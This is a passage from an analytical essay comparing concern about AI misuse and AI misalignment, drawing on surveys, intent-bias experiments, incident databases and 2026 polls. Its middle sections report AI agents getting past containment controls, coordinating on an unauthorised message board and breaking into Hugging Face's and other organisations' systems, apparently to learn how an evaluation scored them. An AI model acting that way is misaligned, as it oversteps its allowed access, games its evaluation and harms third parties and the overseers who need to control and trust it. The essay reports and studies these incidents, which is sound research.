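Their answers don't support that reading, because the question was about the next unit of effort. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of takeover by misaligned AI and a 5 per cent chance of takeover by people using AI. Many researchers already work on misalignment, so she expects another million dollars to remove only a hundredth of that risk, or 0.1 percentage points. Few work on preventing human takeover, so she expects the same money to remove a twentieth of that risk, or 0.25 points. She would spend it on preventing human takeover, even though she thinks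 takeover by misaligned AI is twice as likely.

Several respondents reasoned this way. One said that all the issues were extremely important and that the answers mainly showed which ones seemed most neglected. Another chose human takeover partly because politicians and the public find it easier to understand, a reason unrelated to the size of the danger. A third gave bioterrorism lower priority because national security agencies would probably handle it, but wanted more work on authoritarian states because those agencies might help create them. So even the result for human takeover isn't an endorsement of work on misuse in general.

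The score for misaligned takeover is also very close to zero. With 59 respondents, it could arise if eight more people said "less" than "more". Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more effort on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less, a split that is not visible in the overall score.

The survey didn't ask for reasons, but a few seem likely. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 has little time to find out whether alignment methods will work. Respondents who expected AGI earlier also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, although the correlation was weak (−0.25). Someone who expects AGI in 2040 may count on AI companies to make progress in the meantime, as many of Gates's interviewees did. Researchers who had barely heard of alignment and leaders who had worked on it for years both seem to have cared less about misalignment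 when they expected AGI later, so what looks like ignorance may partly reflect a later forecast.

Readers of the published results objected to the sample. One argued that the organisers had invited people who already agreed with a particular circle, given them a reading list with memos in favour of work on human takeover, polled them, and presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. This critic estimated that the circle represents perhaps 30 per cent of thinking on AI safety. Another thought the meeting was too big for everyone there to count as a leader. A third pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms, or who expect AGI much later, would rarely attend an event on existential risk.

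The organisers conceded that the event, which was about existential risk, selected for people concerned about it. They replied that attendees' votes had decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading any. This is a fair defence against the charge that the reading list produced the result, but it doesn't make the 59 respondents representative. The critic also suspected that some respondents had asked for more of everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget in which more for one problem meant less for another. If so, the average mixes answers to two different questions.

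Still, the bad principal problem gives people who know the arguments a good reason to worry about human takeover, because a would-be dictator benefits from better alignment too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment techniques may be worth using even if they increase the risk of misuse, depending on how that increase compares with the reduction in misalignment risk. They recommend looking for safety methods that make a takeover less likely without giving anyone fine-grained control over how a system behaves. A person has to understand alignment fairly well to worry about this, so learning about misalignment can also increase concern about misuse.

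### How much of the gap familiarity can explain

Unfamiliarity with the safety arguments probably helps explain why so few AI researchers name misalignment. People can't volunteer a worry they have never heard of, and the newcomers at Harvard did raise their estimates. But a rough calculation from Field's figures suggests that the effect is modest, at least on concern about catastrophe in general. Even if the whole correlation were causal, someone one standard deviation more familiar with instrumental convergence would rate their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated only about 0.27 points lower on a five-point scale (the correlation of 0.23 times the answers' standard deviation of 1.19). Safety researchers' agreement was 1.7 points lower than academics'. Most of that difference must come from something other than knowing the term, such as their forecasts or whatever led them to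 work on safety.

Familiarity with the safety arguments does less to explain why misuse ranks so high. People who understand misalignment still worry about misuse. Safety researchers in 2020 rated misuse about as likely as each of the misalignment scenarios, and the specialists on the MIT and Queensland panel in 2025 put weapons and cyberattacks slightly ahead of misalignment. Informing every AI researcher would therefore probably narrow the gap by raising concern about misalignment, and might bring the two risks roughly level. It probably wouldn't produce a consensus that misalignment comes first, because the people who know the arguments best haven't reached one.

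## Whether people overweight deliberate harm

Unfamiliarity with the safety arguments does little to explain why AI researchers rank misuse so high. They may be biased towards seeing a harm as bigger when someone intended it. Or they may be responding sensibly to the evidence, since criminals already do damage with AI and will keep looking for new ways to do it. Advocates need to know which is true, because a fairer comparison of the risks might correct a bias, but if researchers have good reasons for their view, advocates should either offer better ones or agree with them.

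### A town without water

People consider intentional harm worse than accidental harm, a finding that Cushman (2015), in a review of research on moral judgement, calls one of the field's oldest and most reliable. The Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske tested whether intent also changes people's estimates of the damage.

Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They’re Not*, first gave 80 people a story about a profit-sharing company whose employees lose part of their pay after the chief executive makes a bad investment. In one version the investment is a mistake, and in the other he makes it on purpose so that the employees will work harder for future profits. The financial loss was the same, but people who read the second version thought it did more damage to the employees and their families. They may have been right, since being cheated by your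 boss can hurt more than losing the same money through bad luck.

In two further experiments that left much less room for interpretation, participants read about a town with a severe water shortage, watched a series of costs flash up on a screen, such as $80 for lost medical supplies and $600 for ruined crops, and estimated the total. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, people who thought a drought had caused the shortage came within about $100 of the correct total, while those who thought a man had diverted the water on purpose overestimated it by about $2,200.

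Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* gives exact figures for 55 participants. The true total was $2,862. Participants estimated $2,753 when the shortage was unintended and $5,120, which is 79 per cent too high, when it was deliberate. But the article describes the unintended case as an accidental diversion, not a drought. This matters because comparing a man with a drought tests both whether a person caused the harm and whether he meant to. The story about the chief executive avoids this problem, since he makes the investment in both versions.

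Paying people to be accurate didn't remove the bias. Participants also overestimated the damages when Ames and Fiske asked them to enter the sum of the damages and an amount for punishment separately. This makes it less likely that they were including a punishment in the damages because they had nowhere else to put it.

Ames and Fiske think that people exaggerate the damage to build a case against whoever caused it. *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They’re Not* reports that the motive to blame statistically accounted for the whole effect, which fits their explanation. But seeing more damage also gives people more reason to blame, so the statistics alone don't establish which came first.

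The evidence on replication is indirect. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 experiments, including a 2015 follow-up by Ames and Fiske but not the 2013 paper. Beforehand, social scientists traded on which results would hold up. The follow-up was among the 12 they were most confident in, and 10 of those 12 replicated, though this group rate doesn't establish whether any particular study's result is reliable.

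Across all 26, the results that held up averaged about 70 per cent of their original size. If the overestimate in the water experiment shrank in the same proportion, it would fall from $2,258 to roughly $1,600, still more than half the true total.

### Does the bias apply to AI risks?

None of these experiments tested AI researchers or asked about AI. Participants also knew the harm had happened, whereas anyone ranking AI risks has to judge how likely each one is.

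A bias of this size would change which of two risks ranks first only if they were already close. Maria, the invented respondent from earlier, expected 300,000 deaths from an attack with AI and 80 million from a misaligned system, after allowing for how likely each was. If she had inflated the first figure by 79 per cent, the corrected figure would be about 168,000, and misalignment would still come first. The Delphi panel's estimates were much closer, with a 21 per cent chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks and about 17 per cent from misalignment. Inflating the first estimate by a quarter would produce that difference. But Ames and Fiske measured the bias in sums of money, so it may not apply to the panel's probabilities.

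The bias may also be weaker for disasters. In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) found, with some qualifications, that intention predicted blame more strongly when the outcome was minor than when it was severe. Blame is not an estimate of damage, but if the desire to blame inflates those estimates, we would expect less inflation for an engineered pandemic than for a phone scam.

A misaligned system may not seem blameless, either. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and many people would picture such a system as a villain. If so, the bias would increase concern about both misalignment and misuse, and would mainly widen the gap between misuse and ordinary faults, such as a wrong dose. The University College London survey gives little sign of this, because unintended harm had the larger total once it included ordinary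 faults.

Taking intent into account can also be reasonable, because a man who deliberately diverts a town's water may do it again. This doesn't excuse the participants in the water experiment, who only had to add up past costs. But researchers who say what worries them most about AI are thinking about future harm, and intent is relevant evidence of that.

Ames and Fiske suggest that the bias could affect public spending. They argue that policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murders and terrorist attacks when the money might do more good against malnutrition or global warming. Their experiments didn't measure budgets, so this is only a plausible extension of the results.

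A similar experiment on AI would be easy to run. Researchers would all read about the same hospital losing its records and see the same list of costs. One group would read that a criminal had ordered an AI agent to delete the records, a second that the agent had deleted them in pursuit of its own goal, and a third that a software fault had deleted them. Each researcher would add up the costs, then divide a fixed budget between preventing such incidents and other work. It would be a bias if the groups gave different totals, but they might have good reasons if they differed only in how they divided the budget.

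### Three arguments for worrying more about misuse

The simplest argument for worrying more about misuse is that it has already happened. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) mentions fraudsters who used deepfake videos to cheat Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. People can expect more fraud like this without a theory of future AI.

The usual reply is that a record is only a guide to similar cases. Suppose a bank has lost money to 200 cloned-voice scams and never to an AI agent. It can estimate next year's scam losses fairly well. But if it lets an agent move money for the first time in January, the clean record is no evidence about the agent, because no agent could have lost the bank's money before then. This is a good reply, but it also applies to misuse. Two hundred scams are weak evidence about engineered viruses, so precedent supports concern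 about fraud much better than concern about mass killing. Misalignment also has a small record now, because AI agents broke into real systems in 2026.

The argument from adaptation is that criminals respond to defences, whereas faults do not. An error that misplaces a decimal point stays fixed once a programmer corrects it. A filter can therefore protect well against accidents but poorly against criminals. Suppose it blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests. Someone who makes such a request once, by accident, has a 1 per cent chance of getting an answer. A criminal who tries 100 different wordings has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), if the attempts are independent.

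But a misaligned system could also adapt. If it could plan and had something to hide, it could look for gaps in its supervision, just as the criminal looks for gaps in the filter. Even a system that can't plan might adapt, because when developers penalise the bad behaviour they detect, training may favour behaviour they don't detect. A misaligned system might also be harder to deter than a criminal, who can go to prison. The argument is therefore a good reason to worry more about misuse than about ordinary faults, but a much weaker reason to worry more about misuse than misalignment. The Delphi panel's answers fit this, since the experts expected sensible precautions to help only slightly less against weapons and cyberattacks than against misalignment.

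The last argument is that we can predict misuse without assuming anything about the goals of future AI systems. Misuse requires only a dangerous tool and a person willing to use it. Catastrophic misalignment requires that training produces the wrong goal, that the system pursues it competently and that nobody corrects it in time. People who see AI as a normal technology will find this argument especially convincing, because they doubt that anyone would let AI systems act alone where the stakes are high.

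Catastrophic misuse also depends on several assumptions. The AI system has to give the attacker something that a search engine doesn't, and the attacker has to get past the developer's safeguards and then carry out the plan despite practical problems in the physical world. Counting assumptions is also a poor way to compare probabilities. Three independent steps with an 80 per cent chance each have a joint chance of 51 per cent, while a single step might have a chance of 30 per cent. The argument works best for small harms, because a scammer needs little more than one successful phone call, while someone who wants to kill a million people needs many things to go right.

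### Recorded harm compared with written risks

If AI experts overweighted deliberate harm, one might expect it to take up more space in what they write about AI risks than it does in records of actual harm. Rao and colleagues make this comparison possible, though they didn't set out to test for bias. They used three sources:

- **Developers:** descriptions of risks on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The team downloaded 461,181 "model cards", which are documents describing a model, and found 37,401 mentions of risks.
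- **Researchers:** the MIT AI Risk Repository, the catalogue from which the Delphi panel's list came. The edition they used held 967 risks from 43 frameworks.
- **Recorded harm:** 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of AI systems failing or causing harm. This snapshot dates from January 2025.

| Kind of risk | Developers | Researchers | Recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|
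| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | just over 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Faults, discrimination and toxic content | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The third row combines two of the study's categories, and its figure for researchers is what the other rows leave over.

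Malicious use makes up a smaller share of what developers and researchers write about than of recorded harm, the opposite of what a bias towards deliberate harm would predict. Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups tend to overlook it, probably because it depends on human behaviour that is hard to foresee. Its share of developers' writing had quadrupled since 2022, but only to 4 per cent.

Most of the recorded malicious use was fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, which made up 15 per cent of all incidents. Disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence made up another 7 per cent, and very few incidents of malicious use involved weapons or cyberattacks. The record is therefore a good reason to worry about cloned voices, but it provides hardly any evidence about engineered viruses, which worried most respondents to the AI Impacts survey.

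In the incident record, as in the University College London survey, the result depends on what counts as unintended harm. "AI pursuing its own goals", the category closest to misalignment, accounts for less than 1 per cent of incidents, or fewer than nine out of 869, which is far below the share for misuse. But faults, discrimination and toxic content account for 51 per cent, more than twice the share of malicious use. These incidents include a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers, and an image search whose first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll. Some toxic content is deliberate, but most of the harm in this group is probably unintended. Someone who ranked risks only by past incidents would therefore put accidents first, misuse second and misalignment third.

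### How the MIT repository records intent

The 17 per cent for researchers is a share of topics, not a count of the risks that involve intent. The MIT repository classifies causes separately, with a scheme adapted from one by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The scheme asks whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the cause is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. The first two answers produce four combinations, shown here with invented examples:

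| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | A criminal clones a voice to steal money | A nurse trusts a chatbot that was never meant to calculate doses |
| **AI system** | An agent hides its plan from its overseers | A model misreads a decimal point |

Only the top left cell counts as misuse in the concern gap. If every "intentional" risk counted, misuse would also include the agent that hides its plan, which is one of the clearest cases of misalignment. Sorting risks only by whether a human or an AI causes them would group the careless nurse with the criminal.

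This scheme would give a better test than comparing topics if somebody applied both questions to incidents as well as written risks. Some cases would still be hard to classify. Investigators can often establish what a fraudster intended, but experts disagree about whether AI systems have goals at all, and a news report rarely contains enough information to judge intent.

### How far to trust the comparison

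Rao and colleagues warn that the incident database may reflect biases in media coverage. If journalists share the bias that Ames and Fiske found, they will think deliberate harms are more serious and report them more often, and misuse will be overrepresented in the database. A small bias in reporting would be enough to close the gap for researchers. If the press were about 1.4 times as likely to report an incident of malicious use as any other, the true share would be 17 per cent rather than 22. For the true share to be as low as the developers' 4 per cent, the press would have to be nearly seven times as likely to report malicious use.

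Victims may also notice some harms more easily than others. A woman who sends money to a fake version of her brother soon finds out that someone has cheated her. A patient whose dose was slightly wrong may never learn that an AI system had anything to do with it. Rao and colleagues also point out that social and economic harms develop slowly and are harder to trace, so they seldom make the news. But the victims of the most successful spies and hackers never find out what happened either. Some of these gaps would lead people to overweight deliberate harm and others to underweight it, and nobody knows how large they are.

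The labelling may also have widened the gap. People sorted the MIT repository by hand, but Rao and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to sort the incidents and the developers' risks. When they tested the model on the repository, its labels matched the human ones 83 per cent of the time. Its most common mistake was labelling risks as malicious use when people had put them in other categories, which it did with 32 risks. If the test covered all 967 risks, those mistakes alone would raise the share of researchers' risks labelled as malicious use from 17 to about 20 per cent. That increase is more than half of the gap between the researchers' share and the share in recorded harm. The model presumably missed some malicious uses too, which would offset part of the increase. Rao and colleagues think many of the 32 labels were defensible because the categories overlap.

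The 4 per cent figure for developers has other problems. About 85 per cent of the cards with a section on risks had no substantive content there, usually because the developer had left the default template unchanged. Many of the rest were copies, and the figure counts every copy. If the maker of a popular model writes about bias and a thousand people adapt that model, the same worry can be counted a thousand times. The developer of a model that identifies birds also has little reason to discuss fraud. So the low figure partly reflects poor documentation, and it is weak evidence of what developers would say they fear if asked.

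Neither percentage measures how much harm people expect. The space a risk gets in a document is a weak measure of concern, because someone writing a risk framework tries to cover everything and may give one line to the risk that worries her most. Counting incidents has a similar problem, because the database treats a scam that ruins a family and an embarrassing image search as one incident each.

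Even so, these records do not suggest that AI experts pay too much attention to misuse as a whole. Judged by its share of recorded harm, misalignment is the risk that gets too much attention. AI systems pursuing their own goals account for under 1 per cent of that harm, while 4.0 per cent of the University College London respondents named alignment and control as their main worry. Few safety researchers would accept recorded harm as the standard, because they are worried about systems more capable than any in the database. People who fear engineered pandemics can reject it for the same reason.

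## Public opinion after AI agents broke into real systems in 2026

Rao and colleagues counted incidents up to January 2025, when hardly any cases of misalignment had been recorded. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. An event like this might change the minds of people who put misuse first because misalignment seems theoretical. Pollsters surveyed Americans about AI repeatedly over the next three months, and one pollster asked directly whether they worried more about harmful people or autonomous agents.

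### What became known between July and September

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. They were running with reduced safeguards, and most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI had not released. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also reached a customer of Modal Labs and a user's account at another service.

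Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

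Other developers' models did similar things. On 30 July Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported that the company disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

### What kind of harm was it?

Under the definitions used for the concern gap, the break-ins were accidents rather than misuse, because neither the developers nor any user intended them. OpenAI's staff gave the agents hacking tasks, but attacking Hugging Face wasn't one of them.

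The OpenAI case also involved misalignment. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, and traced the behaviour back to May, more than two months before the break-in. Investigators suggest that the agent broke into a company to learn how a test was scored. That would fit specification gaming, as with the coding system whose only goal was to get its changes accepted.

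However, people made the break-in easier. Axios reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Before the Uber crash, engineers had switched off the emergency braking. In both cases, an account of only the machine's last action leaves out the points where different human decisions could have prevented the harm.

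The Anthropic cases are harder to place in the DeepMind scheme, which depends on what the system "knew". Suppose a faulty set-up leads a model to treat a real company's server as a practice target. The harm is an accident, but the scheme classes it as a mistake if nothing available to the model showed that the server was real, and as misalignment if the model had that information and attacked anyway.

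None of this was a loss of control in the sense that people could no longer stop a system. OpenAI's staff could have ended the evaluation in June. But neither company knew about the attack for a time, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and being able to stop a system is little help to people who don't know what it is doing.

### People or agents?

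On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported how American adults answered when asked which concerned them more:

- 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity.
- 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity.
- 2 per cent volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12 per cent gave no opinion.

Among those who picked a side, 61 per cent chose human use (52 ÷ 85). Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded in the release that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. But the question measured only how many people leaned each way, while "much more worried" describes how strongly they felt.

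An invented example shows how far apart these can be. A hundred people rate their worry about each danger from 0 to 10, then choose between the two:

| Number of people | Worry about human use | Worry about agents | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 9 | 8 | Human use |
| 33 | 8 | 9 | Agents |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | Neither |
| Average | 8.52 | 8.33 | |

Everyone in this group is very worried about both dangers, and the average ratings differ by less than a fifth of a point. Yet human use leads by 19 points when people must choose one, the same margin as in the poll. The margin would be the same if the 52 people who chose human use had rated their worry about agents at 0.

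The real respondents were probably closer to the first version. In the same poll, 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 per cent very and 35 per cent somewhat). Only 48 per cent did not choose human use, so even if all of them were concerned, at least 25 per cent of respondents both chose human use and were concerned about survival. That is nearly half of the 52 per cent who chose human use. Some of these people may have been thinking of AI weapons under human command, because the survival question doesn't mention agents.

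The choice was also ambiguous. "AI being used by humans" covers everything from phone scams to war, while "autonomous AI agents" is a narrower and less familiar idea. A respondent who was angry with OpenAI for running risky tests could reasonably have blamed humans, even though the harm was an accident. Such anger would be unsurprising, since 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

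Someone worried that a medical chatbot might give the wrong dose had no obvious option to choose. This omission matters because people mention ordinary faults when pollsters let them answer in their own words. In Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), Americans who thought AI was unsafe gave inaccurate information as one of their main reasons, along with malicious use and too little control and regulation.

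Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed in October, wouldn't have fitted neatly into Quinnipiac's question either. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, he names job losses, including his own, as his greatest concern, and pictures driverless trucks on the motorway day and night. He then brings up *The Terminator*, in which robots kill people. His first worry is structural and his second is about machines, so Quinnipiac would presumably have had to count him under agents or no opinion.

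People can also worry less about loss of control when the alternative is not misuse. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* describes a poll in which voters chose between AI disrupting the economy and AI falling out of human control, and leaned towards the economy as the greater concern. So respondents to Quinnipiac's poll may have chosen human use partly because people worry more about dangers they already know, whether or not anyone intends them.

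### Rating each danger separately

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, that asked about each danger separately. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac's poll two weeks later found the same order, but in the CBS survey a majority also worried about models acting on their own.

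A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults had found a similar pattern in August 2025, almost a year before the break-in at Hugging Face. Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* reports that 77 per cent worried about political chaos caused by rivals of the United States, which is a deliberate harm. Futurism reports that 67 per cent in the same poll thought AI would have consequences beyond our control. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44 per cent held both views (77 + 67 − 100). However, "beyond our control" could describe lost jobs as well as AI systems that disobey people.

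The October polls don't contain a clean comparison. ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, with a margin of error of two points for the full sample. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a copy of ABC's report on the poll, gives the shares who saw a "high risk" of various consequences as AI grows:

| Possible consequence | Saw a high risk |
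|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappearing | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The first figure, 73 per cent, may not reflect the summer's news, although OpenAI's agents did hack secure systems. Criminals also use AI to hack, and the item could describe hacking with or without a person's order, so some respondents may have had criminals in mind and others runaway agents. An analyst could count the whole figure under misuse or misalignment, as with the Delphi panel's "dangerous capabilities". The third item is closer to the passive form of loss of control, in which people gradually stop exercising judgement, than to anything that happened at Hugging Face.

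The Los Angeles Times article reports a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Most Democrats and Republicans agreed. This is strong support for a policy, but it is weaker evidence of fear, because people can think it very important that the government keep drinking water clean without expecting anyone to poison it. About as many wanted the government to protect workers. The article doesn't report a comparable question about misuse.

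Answers about extinction vary even more with the wording. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but only 33 per cent in the ABC poll saw a high risk of extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent, the median that AI researchers gave AI Impacts in 2023, could agree that AI might destroy humanity and be somewhat concerned without calling the risk high or feeling "terrified". The ABC figure is closest to the 38 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll who were *very* concerned, which suggests that between a third and two-fifths of Americans take the danger very seriously.

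### Did concern change after July?

The polls don't show whether the gap between concern about misuse and concern about misalignment narrowed after the break-ins. Quinnipiac had polled Americans about AI in April 2025 and March 2026, but its September release gives no earlier figure to compare with the 19-point lead for human use over agents.

Pollsters did repeat some broader questions. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53 per cent did. The summer's news may have changed how much people feared rogue agents, but it didn't make them more pessimistic about AI in everyday life.

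The Straits Times reports that 39 per cent of 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September thought AI's effect on society was negative. That was up from 36 per cent in August and the highest since the pollsters introduced the question in March. If the August sample was about as large, the margin of error on the change is nearly four points, so chance alone could easily produce a three-point rise. August is also a poor baseline for measuring the incidents' effect, because the first news of the Hugging Face attack came out in July.

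The polls don't clearly show whether opinion about the speed of AI development changed between February and October. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63 per cent for February. YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent said AI was moving too fast in a poll on 9 to 11 May, and the AP-NORC poll in October found 64 per cent. The three polls asked different questions, and Pew let people say they weren't sure, which 16 per cent did. Without them, the February figure would be 75 per cent (63 ÷ 84). The answers published for October leave almost nobody unsure, so one could read the change since February as a rise of one point or a fall of eleven.

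Comparisons over longer periods are hard to interpret because they also capture reactions to other events. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. Over those almost two years, people also had other reasons to be angry, including jobs, schools and data centres. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent in 2025.

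The closest earlier survey on rogue AI is Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, which found in July and August 2025 that 69 per cent were concerned about AI dominating humans. Quinnipiac's figure of 73 per cent doesn't establish a four-point rise, because it measured concern about extinction rather than domination, and the scales differed too. Verasight offered three degrees of concern and only one answer for people who knew the topic but weren't concerned, whereas Quinnipiac offered two answers for concerned people and two for unconcerned people. A person with a faint worry might have said "somewhat concerned" to Verasight and "not so concerned" to Quinnipiac. The share giving stronger answers was lower in 2026, when 38 per cent were very concerned, than in 2025, when 41 per cent were very or extremely concerned.

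One reason there was no clear jump may be that most people were already uneasy. In late June, before the attack on Hugging Face, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. A year earlier, the figures were 50 and 10 per cent.

Even a clear rise in September would be hard to attribute to the break-ins. By then AI companies had also called for a slowdown, and 69 per cent of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed that news. An Anthropic researcher had also publicly resigned because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity. To test the effect of the break-ins properly, pollsters would have had to ask the same people the same question before and after they read about them, and compare their answers with those of a group that read about something else.

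News of the attack would also not necessarily help concern about misalignment catch up with concern about misuse. Agents that can break into a company without instructions might do the same for a criminal, so a reader could come away more afraid of both, or mainly of what criminals will do with such agents. The gap would narrow only if the news increased concern about the agents' own behaviour more than concern about the people who might use them.

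### AI researchers after the break-ins

AI researchers had more reason than the public to reconsider, because the incidents bear on specific claims that many of them had rejected. Some of Gates's interviewees trusted other AI systems or humans to monitor an advanced system, but at OpenAI, people let the test continue after a monitor raised an alarm. Some members of the Delphi panel doubted that AI systems had real goals. They could still hold that view, since an agent may try to understand its test better without having any lasting goal beyond it.

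The surveys by AI Impacts and University College London, like the Delphi study, ended before July 2026, so they can't show whether researchers changed their minds. Individuals' comments since then are suggestive, but they come from people who were already close to the subject and don't show what a typical author of a machine-learning paper now thinks. One of the investigators at OpenAI, who studies dangerous AI behaviour for a living, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a surprise and a major warning shot, and that it might be the last one. The Straits Times also quotes Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

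Repeating an old survey question would be more useful than writing a new one. University College London could repeat its open-ended question to see whether malicious use still ranks well ahead of alignment and control. AI Impacts could ask again whether leading systems are likely to seek power, which its median respondent doubted in 2023. Researchers might also decide that OpenAI mainly had a security problem. In that case, they would want stronger barriers around tests but might not change how they rank the risks.

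## How safety advocates can present the two risks

More than two months after news of the Hugging Face attack, Americans still said they were more concerned about people using AI than about autonomous agents. Advocates who worry mainly about misalignment therefore can't rely on events to persuade the public. They have to decide which risk to mention first, and whether to mention a cause at all.

Suppose an advocate wants a senator to support a bill that requires independent tests of powerful AI models before release. She could open the conversation in any of these ways:

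| Strategy | What she might say |
|---|---|
| Lead with misuse | Terrorists could use these models to design a virus, so someone should check what the models will help with. |
| Lead with misalignment | In July, AI agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. We need to know what a model will do by itself. |
| Present both as results of unsafe development | Companies are racing to release systems they don't understand. Criminals benefit, and the systems themselves misbehave. |
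| Ask for the measure alone | We test medicines before people take them, and we should test powerful AI models too. |

### Leading with misuse

The argument for starting with misuse is that policymakers already worry about terrorism. They can understand the danger of terrorists using AI without accepting a theory about how training affects a system's goals, and advocates can bring up misalignment once policymakers are listening.

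Anthropic argued partly in this way in the summer of 2026, when it published its position on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. According to Willison (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than American companies. He also wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on answers from another developer's model. A reader can accept these arguments without believing that an AI system will ever have goals of its own.

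Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its rivals could not copy its models, which points to the main weakness of the strategy. If the danger is bad people, the obvious remedy is to keep AI under the control of responsible developers, and every developer considers itself responsible. A senator who has heard only about terrorists may be satisfied once companies vet their customers, but vetting would not have stopped OpenAI's agents.

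It is also unclear how strongly messages about misuse move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,063 people in the United States compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Fifteen times, each person saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, mostly on Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and those about existential risk came last.

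This is some evidence that catastrophic misuse is an easier subject than extinction, but it doesn't compare misuse with misalignment directly, because engineered viruses could also cause extinction. The method also measures only relative appeal, so a message can come last and still persuade people. And respondents only predicted which messages would make them sign a petition or contact a representative, and they might not do either.

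*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a LessWrong post by a technology founder new to AI safety, describes a British trial that did measure action. Social Change Lab, a research organisation, ran the trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026. According to the post, participants read about different harms, and more than a quarter then signed a real petition for AI regulation. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. The scores seem to be relative, so the 14 doesn't mean that only 14 per cent of people would act.

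Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. That could be a reason to emphasise misuse, which has an obvious culprit, but people can be just as angry with a company that rushes to release a dangerous system.

### Leading with misalignment

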